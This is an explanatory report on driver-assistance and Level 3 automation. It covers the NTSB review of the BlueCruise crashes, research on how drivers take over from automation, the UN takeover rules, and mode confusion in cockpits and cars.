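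The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and noted that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the monitoring worked as designed but the design was inadequate. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. That is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stopped Honda, and police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

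Ford told Noble that drivers must already have emergency braking on to use BlueCruise 1.4 or later, and that BlueCruise doesn't work above 80 mph. The speed cap applies only to the hands-free mode, since the hands-required mode in the crashed model allowed up to 113 mph. The braking requirement would not have helped in either crash, because both drivers had left emergency braking on and it did not respond. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

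NHTSA can order recalls, and in March 2026 it had three BlueCruise investigations open. In one, it identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving the Ford models under investigation and comparable models.

These counts are hard to turn into a crash rate. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, and Ford reported three fatal crashes with its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025. But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called.

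### Do alerts change what drivers do?

An alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without keeping them there. The two drivers received three alerts in the 30 seconds before their crashes. None of the alerts escalated, so the system must have detected a look toward the windshield after each one. The San Antonio driver was looking mostly at the screen again within 3 seconds of the second alert, which came when the Honda was about 270 meters ahead and in plain view.

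The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before impact, and 3 seconds later the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road. NTSB suspects the driver was holding the phone in line with the road to avoid further alerts. If so, the driver responded to the alert by moving the phone and kept using it.

Over longer periods, warnings do not seem to stop the behavior that triggers them. Mueller and colleagues (2025), whose study NTSB cites, recorded ordinary driving with a Level 2 system that used a torque sensor. Drivers got a first warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. The average doesn't show how they would have behaved without warnings, and they may have been worse. But it suggests that many drivers treat the first warning as a routine prompt to touch the wheel, much as IIHS's Tesla volunteers did once they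 had learned when the reminders came.

NTSB therefore regards monitoring as only one way to keep drivers engaged, and considers designing the automation so that drivers have to stay involved a stronger approach. It cites work by Fuchs and colleagues suggesting that shared steering may help because the car holds the center of the lane less exactly, which drivers notice, and so they stay more engaged. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, which excludes hands-free BlueCruise.

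### What the camera misses

Even a camera that measured gaze perfectly would miss a daydreaming driver. The video in the field trials mostly missed daydreaming, and stricter glance rules would not help detect it.

The Mach-E's camera was not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness either. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from how a person steers, but it does not work while BlueCruise is steering. In the photograph from San Antonio, taken 2 seconds before impact, the driver's left eye appears closed and the right eye is partly open. This may have been a blink, and NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but the system's rating of "attentive" does not rule out drowsiness.

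A stricter system also produces more false alarms. Ford's zones count the side windows as off the road, so the system treats a driver watching a truck merge from the right as distracted. With a 5-second limit this seldom matters, since few people watch a truck for that long without looking ahead. Under a rule that adds up glances, a careful driver in heavy traffic could set off the warning by spending a third of the time looking at mirrors and side windows, unless the software can recognize glances that are part of driving. Drivers who get many such warnings have good reason to ignore them.

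## How fast and how well do drivers take over when asked?

A driver in a Level 3 car is allowed to watch a film until the takeover request sounds. Whether the handover succeeds then depends on how soon and how well the driver acts. Researchers have measured both for more than a decade, mostly in simulators. Drivers who have little time often act sooner but drive worse.

### The standard experiment

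In most of these experiments, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, practices switching the automation on and off, and then lets it drive along a motorway. The researchers distract the volunteer from the road with a side task, such as a game on a tablet. Then the takeover request sounds, usually because something is blocking the lane ahead, and the volunteer has to brake or steer around it before the time budget runs out.

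The simulator records the takeover time and several measures of how well the driver took over. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and researchers record its lowest value. A car 40 m from a stopped truck and travelling at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Peak acceleration measures how hard the driver braked or swerved, and lane deviation measures how far the car strayed from its path. Researchers also count crashes, though a small experiment may produce none.

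*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that became the model for many others. It put 32 BMW employees in a simulator that moved with the simulated car. The car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane freeway while the employees worked on a visual search task. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in the lane, and at the same moment a tone and an icon signaled the drivers to take over. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

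| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the crash at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over acted later than those given 5, but still had more time left. Liang and colleagues report mean takeover times of 2.89 seconds for the 7-second group and 2.10 for the 5-second group, so drivers used about 0.8 of the 2 extra seconds to decide what to do and 1.2 to do it. In the 5-second group, three drivers made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

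Even with 7 seconds to take over, drivers returning from the side task braked and swerved about three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. The difference in peak acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that drivers returning from automation brake and swerve harder in an emergency than that 7 seconds is safer than 5. The groups were also small, with 13 and 15 drivers with usable data after automation and 8 and 5 driving by hand.

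Few drivers in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This did no harm because the researchers had left the middle lane empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have caused collisions in both groups. Many later experiments nevertheless used 7 seconds as their standard time budget.

### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Liang and colleagues took the average of 2.72 seconds and the maximum of 19.79 from this analysis. The 520 takeover times behind those figures are each the mean for one group in one condition, and the shortest is 0.69 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were probably using the time they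 had. By contrast, drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

Comparing averages across experiments can mislead because the experiments differ in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment and averaged the differences.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
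| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Visual side task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

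The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies. The other figures have more support, and a statistical model of all 520 averages confirmed the effects of urgency, handheld devices and visual tasks.

Takeover seems to depend more on what drivers are holding than on what they are looking at. Related work by Zhang suggests that moving the arms from a device to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted screen would be safer.

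Drivers improve with practice, so published averages overstate how well they respond to a first takeover request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a driver's first. The owner of a Level 3 car might get a first urgent request after months of uneventful driving, without recent practice.

Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over, even though the six studies that tested it compared drivers with ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution or get less absorbed in the side task. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones 3.61, but another experiment found almost no difference between age groups.

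A newer pooled analysis of 51 studies also found that drivers take over more slowly when given a longer time budget, but by only 1.8 percent per extra second. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, it found that takeovers were faster in heavier traffic, perhaps because drivers were more alert, and slower when the request was urgent. Differences in how the reviewers selected and classified studies could explain some of the disagreement. The effect of traffic on takeover speed remains unsettled, but later experiments show its effect on takeover quality more clearly.

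### Why more time means slower but better takeovers

Drivers do not always respond as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. When they have time, drivers check the mirrors and shift into a proper driving position before they touch the controls. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers under no time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over, depending on their side task, than drivers under time pressure.

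The delay does little harm if the time budget grows by more than the takeover time does. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review that matched the most common time budgets with their mean takeover times. The last column below shows how hard a car at 120 km/h would have to brake to stop before a stationary obstacle. A driver who acts with t seconds left at speed v is vt away from the obstacle, so stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of v²/(2vt), or v/(2t).

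| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left | Braking needed at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 9.0 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 8.5 m/s² |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 4.2 m/s² |

Drivers given 3 seconds to take over responded almost three times as fast as those given 7, but had to brake about as hard as a car can on a dry road. Drivers given 7 seconds could stop with firm braking or take a moment to check whether the next lane was clear. The 51-study analysis found the same trade-off in measured driving, where shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes.

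Takeover time does not keep rising as drivers get more time to respond. In an experiment at 60 km/h that Liang and colleagues list, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over in 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. In two other experiments, takeover times hardly differed between time budgets of 4 or 4.5 seconds and budgets of 7 or 7.5. Recommended budgets in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers judged success differently. Some wanted a safe and efficient takeover, while others asked drivers what felt comfortable. One group of older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

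A fast first action also doesn't show that the driver has recovered situation awareness. A driver can brake because an alarm has sounded, without yet knowing what is wrong. Gold and colleagues interpreted much of the braking in their experiment as an attempt to gain time for a decision the driver had not yet made. With the crash 5 seconds away, drivers who had been steering by hand, and so were already aware of the situation, acted both faster and more gently than drivers returning from automation. They took an average of 1.23 seconds to act, though this average comes from only four people and excludes one driver who moved before the crash was visible.

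Much of a takeover also happens after the driver's first action. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured the time from a driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. Their 38 participants took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, but under 9 seconds when a crashed car blocked the lane. Having a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made no measurable difference to this time.

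Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard mattered more than the distraction. That may hold only for side tasks like theirs, which left the driver's eyes and hands free. Participants rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than those after no task, so the task can't have been much of a burden. Some of the 15 seconds was probably the time that even an alert driver needs to deal with a moving pedestrian.

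### Why the average driver is the wrong guide

Takeover times are skewed to the right, which means that most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Some drivers may therefore exceed a time budget of 7 seconds even when the mean takeover time is 3 seconds. A common way to describe such times is a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve.

Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. The logarithms then have a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, a standard deviation of 0.472 and a mean of ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 0.987)/0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above that mean. About 2.1 percent of drivers, or roughly one in 47, would therefore take longer than 7 seconds. A bell curve fitted directly to the times would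 give 0.4 percent.

The example is invented, but its skew is realistic. Its mean is 1.118 times its median, close to the ratio of 1.123 in the 14 studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

A driver who acts just before the 7 seconds are up is also too late to avoid the obstacle. If steering around it takes 2 seconds, the roughly 9 percent of drivers who take longer than 5 seconds to act start too late.

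Holding a phone makes this much worse. Adding the 1.33 seconds from the pooled studies raises the mean to 4.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer mean times also vary more (a correlation of 0.82), so it is reasonable to assume that the spread grows in proportion to the mean. On that assumption, about 10 percent of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. Lengthening the budget to 10 seconds would reduce the late share to about 2 percent, roughly what it is for drivers without a phone who have 7 seconds.

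Real drivers may be slower still, since mean takeover times leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show what time budget is safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Better alerts, earlier cues and adaptive budgets

The simplest way to help is to make the request harder to miss. In an experiment by Yoon, Kim and Ji, summarized by Liang and colleagues, drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert, 2.23 to a sound and 2.18 to a vibration. Pairs of these alerts averaged between 1.88 and 2.05 seconds, and all three together averaged 1.95. Individual times had a standard deviation of about a second, so the differences among the combinations mean little.

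A second kind of signal is worth having because drivers may miss a single one, but further refinements have done little to speed up takeovers. In the pooled studies, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times. They might still help drivers choose the right maneuver, which takeover time does not measure.

Another approach is to warn drivers twice, first to get ready and then to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers with 7 seconds between the alerts had enough awareness, performed well and were highly satisfied. With 9 seconds, they turned more of their attention back to their side task. Two-stage alerts therefore suit planned handovers better than sudden ones.

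Cues can also keep the driver roughly informed before any request to take over. In *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car while a device gave some of them vibrations that stood for different road and traffic situations. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly, and their game scores were no worse. They also looked up less often, so a driver who relies on the vibrations may miss anything they do not cover. Pandey did not ask anyone to take over, so it is unknown whether the cues would improve a handover.

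Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to the driver and the situation. In their simulator experiment, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a 7-second budget each time, while the researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to the obstacle and felt less safe. The memory task also made them feel less safe and reduced their minimum time to collision, but it did not make them brake or steer measurably harder.

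Drivers did best when they acted within 1 to 2 seconds of the 7-second budget everyone had, leaving a takeover buffer (the time left after they acted) of 5 to 6 seconds. They may have done well because they were skilled or the traffic was light, so the result does not prove that slow drivers would do equally well with a longer buffer. It does show that speed can be a good sign when the budget is fixed. However, some people act quickly because they are ready and others because they are rushed, and takeover time alone is not enough to distinguish them.

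After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their preferred time budget was about 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so a driver who took 3 seconds wanted about 8.7 seconds. The researchers used these answers to derive a rule in which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average difference between the resulting budgets and what drivers wanted was 13 percent smaller than with a fixed 7-second budget.

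That is a modest gain, and no participant experienced the adaptive budgets. The rule also has an odd jump. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a prediction of 3.1 gets only 8.4. A smoother formula could easily fix this. Sudden handovers are a harder problem because the car has little extra time to give, and Liang and colleagues limit their proposal to non-urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, which would give every driver more time.

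### Sleepy drivers and real roads

Most experiments keep participants busy, but many drivers of automated cars will have little to do, and long, uneventful trips make people sleepy. The pooled figure of 1.19 extra seconds for drivers with their eyes closed gives some idea of the resulting delay. However, it comes from very few studies, and someone resting their eyes in a laboratory may become alert faster than a tired person on the way home.

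In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, fatigued drivers who had 5 seconds to take over also did so less well than alert drivers. They braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing.

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested adding peppermint scent to an audible takeover request. Participants monitored a monotonous automated drive for 20 minutes before the request sounded. In some trials, an experimenter released the scent either with the sound or 3 seconds before it. Technical failures reduced the 54 planned trials to 33. Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when it was released with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it was released earlier. Because many drivers may miss the scent, it could at most supplement a sound. Wang and colleagues did not measure when the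 scent reached participants, and they draw no conclusion about the best timing.

It is also uncertain how well simulator times apply to real roads. Only 5 of the 129 pooled studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the 2.72-second average in the pooled studies. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 48 meters in the extra 1.58 seconds.

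Manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and watching the road, while many of the volunteers in simulators were playing games, so the comparison doesn't show that real drivers are twice as fast. But volunteers may also act more slowly in a simulator than they would in traffic, because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues argue that simulators may still show correctly which conditions help or harm, even if the number of seconds is wrong. The finding that a handheld device slows drivers' responses is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figure of 1.33 seconds.

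### The UN's ten-second rule

Regulators still had to choose a number. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The details below come from the version in force since January 2023.

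The request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. As soon as it starts, the car must shut off any film or game on its built-in screens. It can't shut off the driver's own phone, which the pooled studies suggest is the worse distraction. The car keeps driving during the request and may slow down, but normally may not stop. If the driver hasn't responded within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a maneuver to stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. A severe failure of the system or the vehicle can trigger that maneuver immediately.

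For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to wait, get no response and still stop before the event. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m during a 10-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this stop, takes another 163 m. The request therefore has to come at least 524 m ahead, or about 14.5 seconds at full speed, which is twice the time drivers usually get in laboratory studies.

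For an unexpected event, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It then waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, though the obstacle may be less than 10 seconds away. Unlike the simulated cars in most experiments, a car that meets the regulation must keep handling the situation while it waits, including braking hard to avoid a collision. A driver still looking for the brake pedal after 5 seconds would have hit the crashed vehicles in Gold's scenario, but an approved car should brake automatically as a backup.

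The regulation also guards against some hasty takeovers. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request, the car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze toward the road or mirrors. But steering firmly enough, or braking while holding the wheel, generally also switches the system off, so a startled driver can still take over before understanding the situation.

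The driver must stay available throughout the trip. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second triggers a takeover request. The car must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within every 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. These checks should catch many sleeping drivers before they have to take over, which protects better than giving drivers a few more seconds to do so.

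### Level 3 on the market

Mercedes gave its drivers 10 seconds to resume control, the regulation's minimum, according to Liang and colleagues. In the log-normal example, about one driver in 370 would take longer than that.

In 2026 Mercedes and BMW both withdrew their Level 3 systems for what they said were commercial reasons. The systems were expensive, too few customers wanted them, and they worked only in narrow conditions. Those conditions were partly due to the regulation. It restricts the systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and its original version set a maximum speed of 60 km/h, so a car could drive itself in little more than a motorway traffic jam.

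Neither company blamed failed takeovers for the withdrawal, and it is not evidence that drivers could not manage them. But the need for a fallback driver may have weakened demand. The driver can watch a film but has to stay belted in the driver's seat, awake and ready to drive within 10 seconds, and some buyers may have decided that this was not worth the price.

General Motors and Volkswagen are still preparing Level 3 systems, while Mercedes is extending its Level 2 system to more roads. Simulators can't supply a large record of ordinary owners taking over on real roads after months in which nothing went wrong. With fewer Level 3 cars on sale, researchers will have to wait longer for that record.

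## Why do people lose track of who is in control?

A driver can look up in time, take hold of the wheel and still mishandle a takeover because they are wrong about what the car is doing. This is called mode confusion, and it differs from inattention because it can affect even someone who is watching closely. A mode is one of the settings in which a machine can run, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, treats such errors as joint failures, which require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

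### Automation surprises

Airline pilots dealt with large numbers of automatic modes long before drivers did. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed path from takeoff to landing. They repeat Earl Wiener's list of the three questions pilots most often ask in automated cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods add a fourth, how the aircraft got into that mode, and call the events that prompt these questions automation surprises.

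Simple machines change what they are doing only when the operator does something, but a flight management system can change mode by itself, sometimes because of a setting the crew entered much earlier. A confused pilot can therefore cause trouble by failing to act, as well as by doing the wrong thing. Sarter and Woods describe a crash in which a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was so close to that target, the selection also changed the mode, which the pilot probably did not expect. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

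Sarter and Woods argue that pilots lose track of which mode is active because they have gaps in their knowledge of the modes and because displays make the active mode hard to see. On one aircraft, pilots entered vertical speed and descent angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

The researchers also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip full of events that tested their grasp of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they left it on. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those followed procedure without understanding why. Some pilots could explain the modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Fourteen pilots thought at least one method would switch off the automatic approach when it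 would not. The researchers deliberately chose difficult events, so these rates do not show how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot in the right seat said, "I have the controls." The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

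The final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describes confusion about the automation as well as about who was flying. The co-pilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, probably influenced him. The crossbars disappeared when the speed data failed and later came back automatically in a different mode, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of level flight. Neither pilot mentioned the change, and the BEA thinks the co-pilot may have followed the crossbars, believing they would keep the aircraft level.

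The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the measured airspeed had become too low for the system to treat its data as valid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the co-pilot reacted by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

The two pilots also lost track of each other's actions. Their sidesticks, the small control levers beside each seat, are not linked, so neither could easily see or feel what the other was doing. About 90 seconds after the autopilot switched off, the left-seat co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority over the other stick. The right-seat co-pilot took priority back almost at once without announcing it.

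The pilots of Air France Flight 447 exchanged control without announcing it, which the BEA treats as a sign that the division of work in the cockpit had already broken down. People often describe the crash as two pilots steering against each other, but the simultaneous inputs in the BEA's flight history came later, about 40 seconds before impact, when it was almost certainly too late to recover.

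Despite the pilots' confusion, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The ruling reversed a lower court's decision. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal and pointed out that the prosecutors had argued for a different outcome.

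### Asiana 214

In the Asiana crash, the pilots lost track of what was controlling their speed, although they knew who was steering. On July 6, 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start climbing toward a preset altitude, then switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, which left the levers where they were. The pilot expected it to maintain the aircraft's speed, as it did in most other modes.

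The display showed the word "HOLD", but the crew did not realize what it meant for their speed, which fell more than 30 knots below the target. They tried to climb away too late, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. US investigators said the causes included the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed. They also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not explain the system well enough.

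### Cars that switch off one job at a time

In a partially automated car, some driver actions switch off both the automatic steering and the cruise control, while others switch off only one. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands with the expectations of 838 survey respondents, most of them in the United States and Britain.

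Turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering in five of the nine brands, but all nine kept controlling the speed. About 46 percent of respondents wrongly thought the driver would have to control the speed after turning the wheel. Drivers who believe this might be startled when the car accelerates.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Pressing the brake switched off cruise control in all nine brands and automatic steering in five. Yet about 13 percent of respondents expected the car to keep controlling its speed after they braked, and 23 percent expected it to keep steering. On average, fewer than 3 percent of answers were "I don't know", so most people who were wrong did not realize they didn't know. However, the questions did not specify a car, and many respondents had never used either feature. Owners who have learned how their own car responds may make fewer mistakes in it,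 but they may still be wrong about a rental car.

A single product can also have modes that give the driver different duties. Ford's BlueCruise, which was on in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode, according to the NTSB. A driver who is busy overtaking may miss the new icon. At 80 mph, the car travels about 540 meters in the 15 seconds before its first warning to hold the wheel.

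### Four modes and twelve ways to be wrong

A simple model shows which mistakes matter most. Suppose a car has the four modes below, each giving the car one more job than the one before.

| Mode | Steering | Speed and distance | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Cruise only | Driver | Car | Driver |
| Level 2 | Car | Car | Driver |
| Level 3 | Car | Car | Car |

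The car has four modes, and the driver can mistake each one for any of the other three, which makes 12 possible mismatches. In six of them, the driver thinks the car is doing more than it is, so at least one job goes undone, while in the other six the driver thinks it is doing less, so the driver and the car both try to do the same job. The next table shows how a driver could get into some of these mismatches by missing a mode change or assuming one that did not happen.

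| Actual change | What triggers it | What the driver believes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 → cruise only | Driver steers around debris | Car is still in Level 2 | Car holds its speed but drifts out of its lane |
| Level 2 → manual | Driver's foot touches the brake | Car is still in Level 2 | Nobody steers or keeps a safe distance |
| Level 3 → manual | Driver accepts a takeover request | Car has returned to Level 2 | Driver watches the road but leaves the steering to a system that is off |
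| None, stays in Level 2 | Driver tries to start Level 3 where it is unavailable | Car is in Level 3 | Driver looks away and nobody watches the road |
| Level 2 → cruise only | Driver steers onto an exit ramp | Car is in manual | Car accelerates toward its set speed on the ramp |

Drivers may have very little time to discover the mistake. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane has 0.9 meters to spare on each side. If it is traveling at 110 km/h and points one degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at 30.6 × sin 1°, or about 0.53 meters per second, and reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. The average takeover time in the simulator studies was longer than that, even though a takeover request had usually alerted those drivers.

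With *n* modes there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible mismatches. Adding a separate hands-free mode to this car would raise the number from 12 to 20. Not all of them are equally likely, but the designers have to prevent each one or the driver has to learn it.

### How often drivers get it wrong

*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports several of these mistakes from a study on a public highway in Gothenburg. Sixteen drivers used a Volvo that appeared to offer manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving, but a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car during "Level 3". Each trip lasted about 45 minutes, and the researchers explained the modes beforehand.

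| Observed behavior | Drivers (of 16) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident with a pedal | 3 | 6 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required them on | 5 | 11 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3, which did not | 3 | 12 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. Two of the three drivers who were confused after a takeover request had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had switched to manual. All three were responding to their first takeover request, so this confusion may go away with a little experience. The same drivers kept switching Level 2 off by accident, and they could see that it was off but did not understand why.

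This behavior does not always prove mode confusion. A driver who lets go of the wheel in Level 2 may think the car is in Level 3, may have forgotten the rule, or may be testing what the car can do. Two of the 11 hands-off cases looked like tests, with the driver's hands hovering near the wheel. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* criticizes researchers for treating the wrong behavior as proof of a wrong belief. Asking drivers which mode they think they are in is better, although the question may prompt them to check. An earlier road study of a Tesla Model S, *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, also reported mode errors, so the problem also occurs in cars without a Level 3 mode.

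Some owners do not know which features their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Seventeen percent wrongly said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent wrongly said it had no lane keeping. Because every car in the sample should have had both features, the survey could not detect owners who believe their car has a feature it lacks, which is probably a more dangerous mistake.

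Product names may contribute to such beliefs. Mohammad and colleagues cite earlier research supporting clear names that do not mislead, but their own survey did not compare names. Owners who were both correct and confident tended to have used the features before or received clear feedback from the car or an explanation from the dealer.

### Fewer modes and clearer displays

The most direct remedy is to remove modes, as Sarter and Woods recommended. Kim and colleagues cite some experimental support for this, a study by Feldhütter and others in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2. But removing Level 2 from a car with Level 3 would leave the driver steering by hand wherever Level 3 does not work, and carmakers have little reason to sell such a car. Mohammad and colleagues consider strict limits on the number of modes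 impractical because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much.

Manufacturers could still make their modes behave alike. After their survey, Kim and colleagues proposed that a takeover request should always end in manual driving, which is what more than 90 percent of respondents already expected. Even a sensible rule will surprise some people the first time, as shown by the two Gothenburg drivers who expected Level 2.

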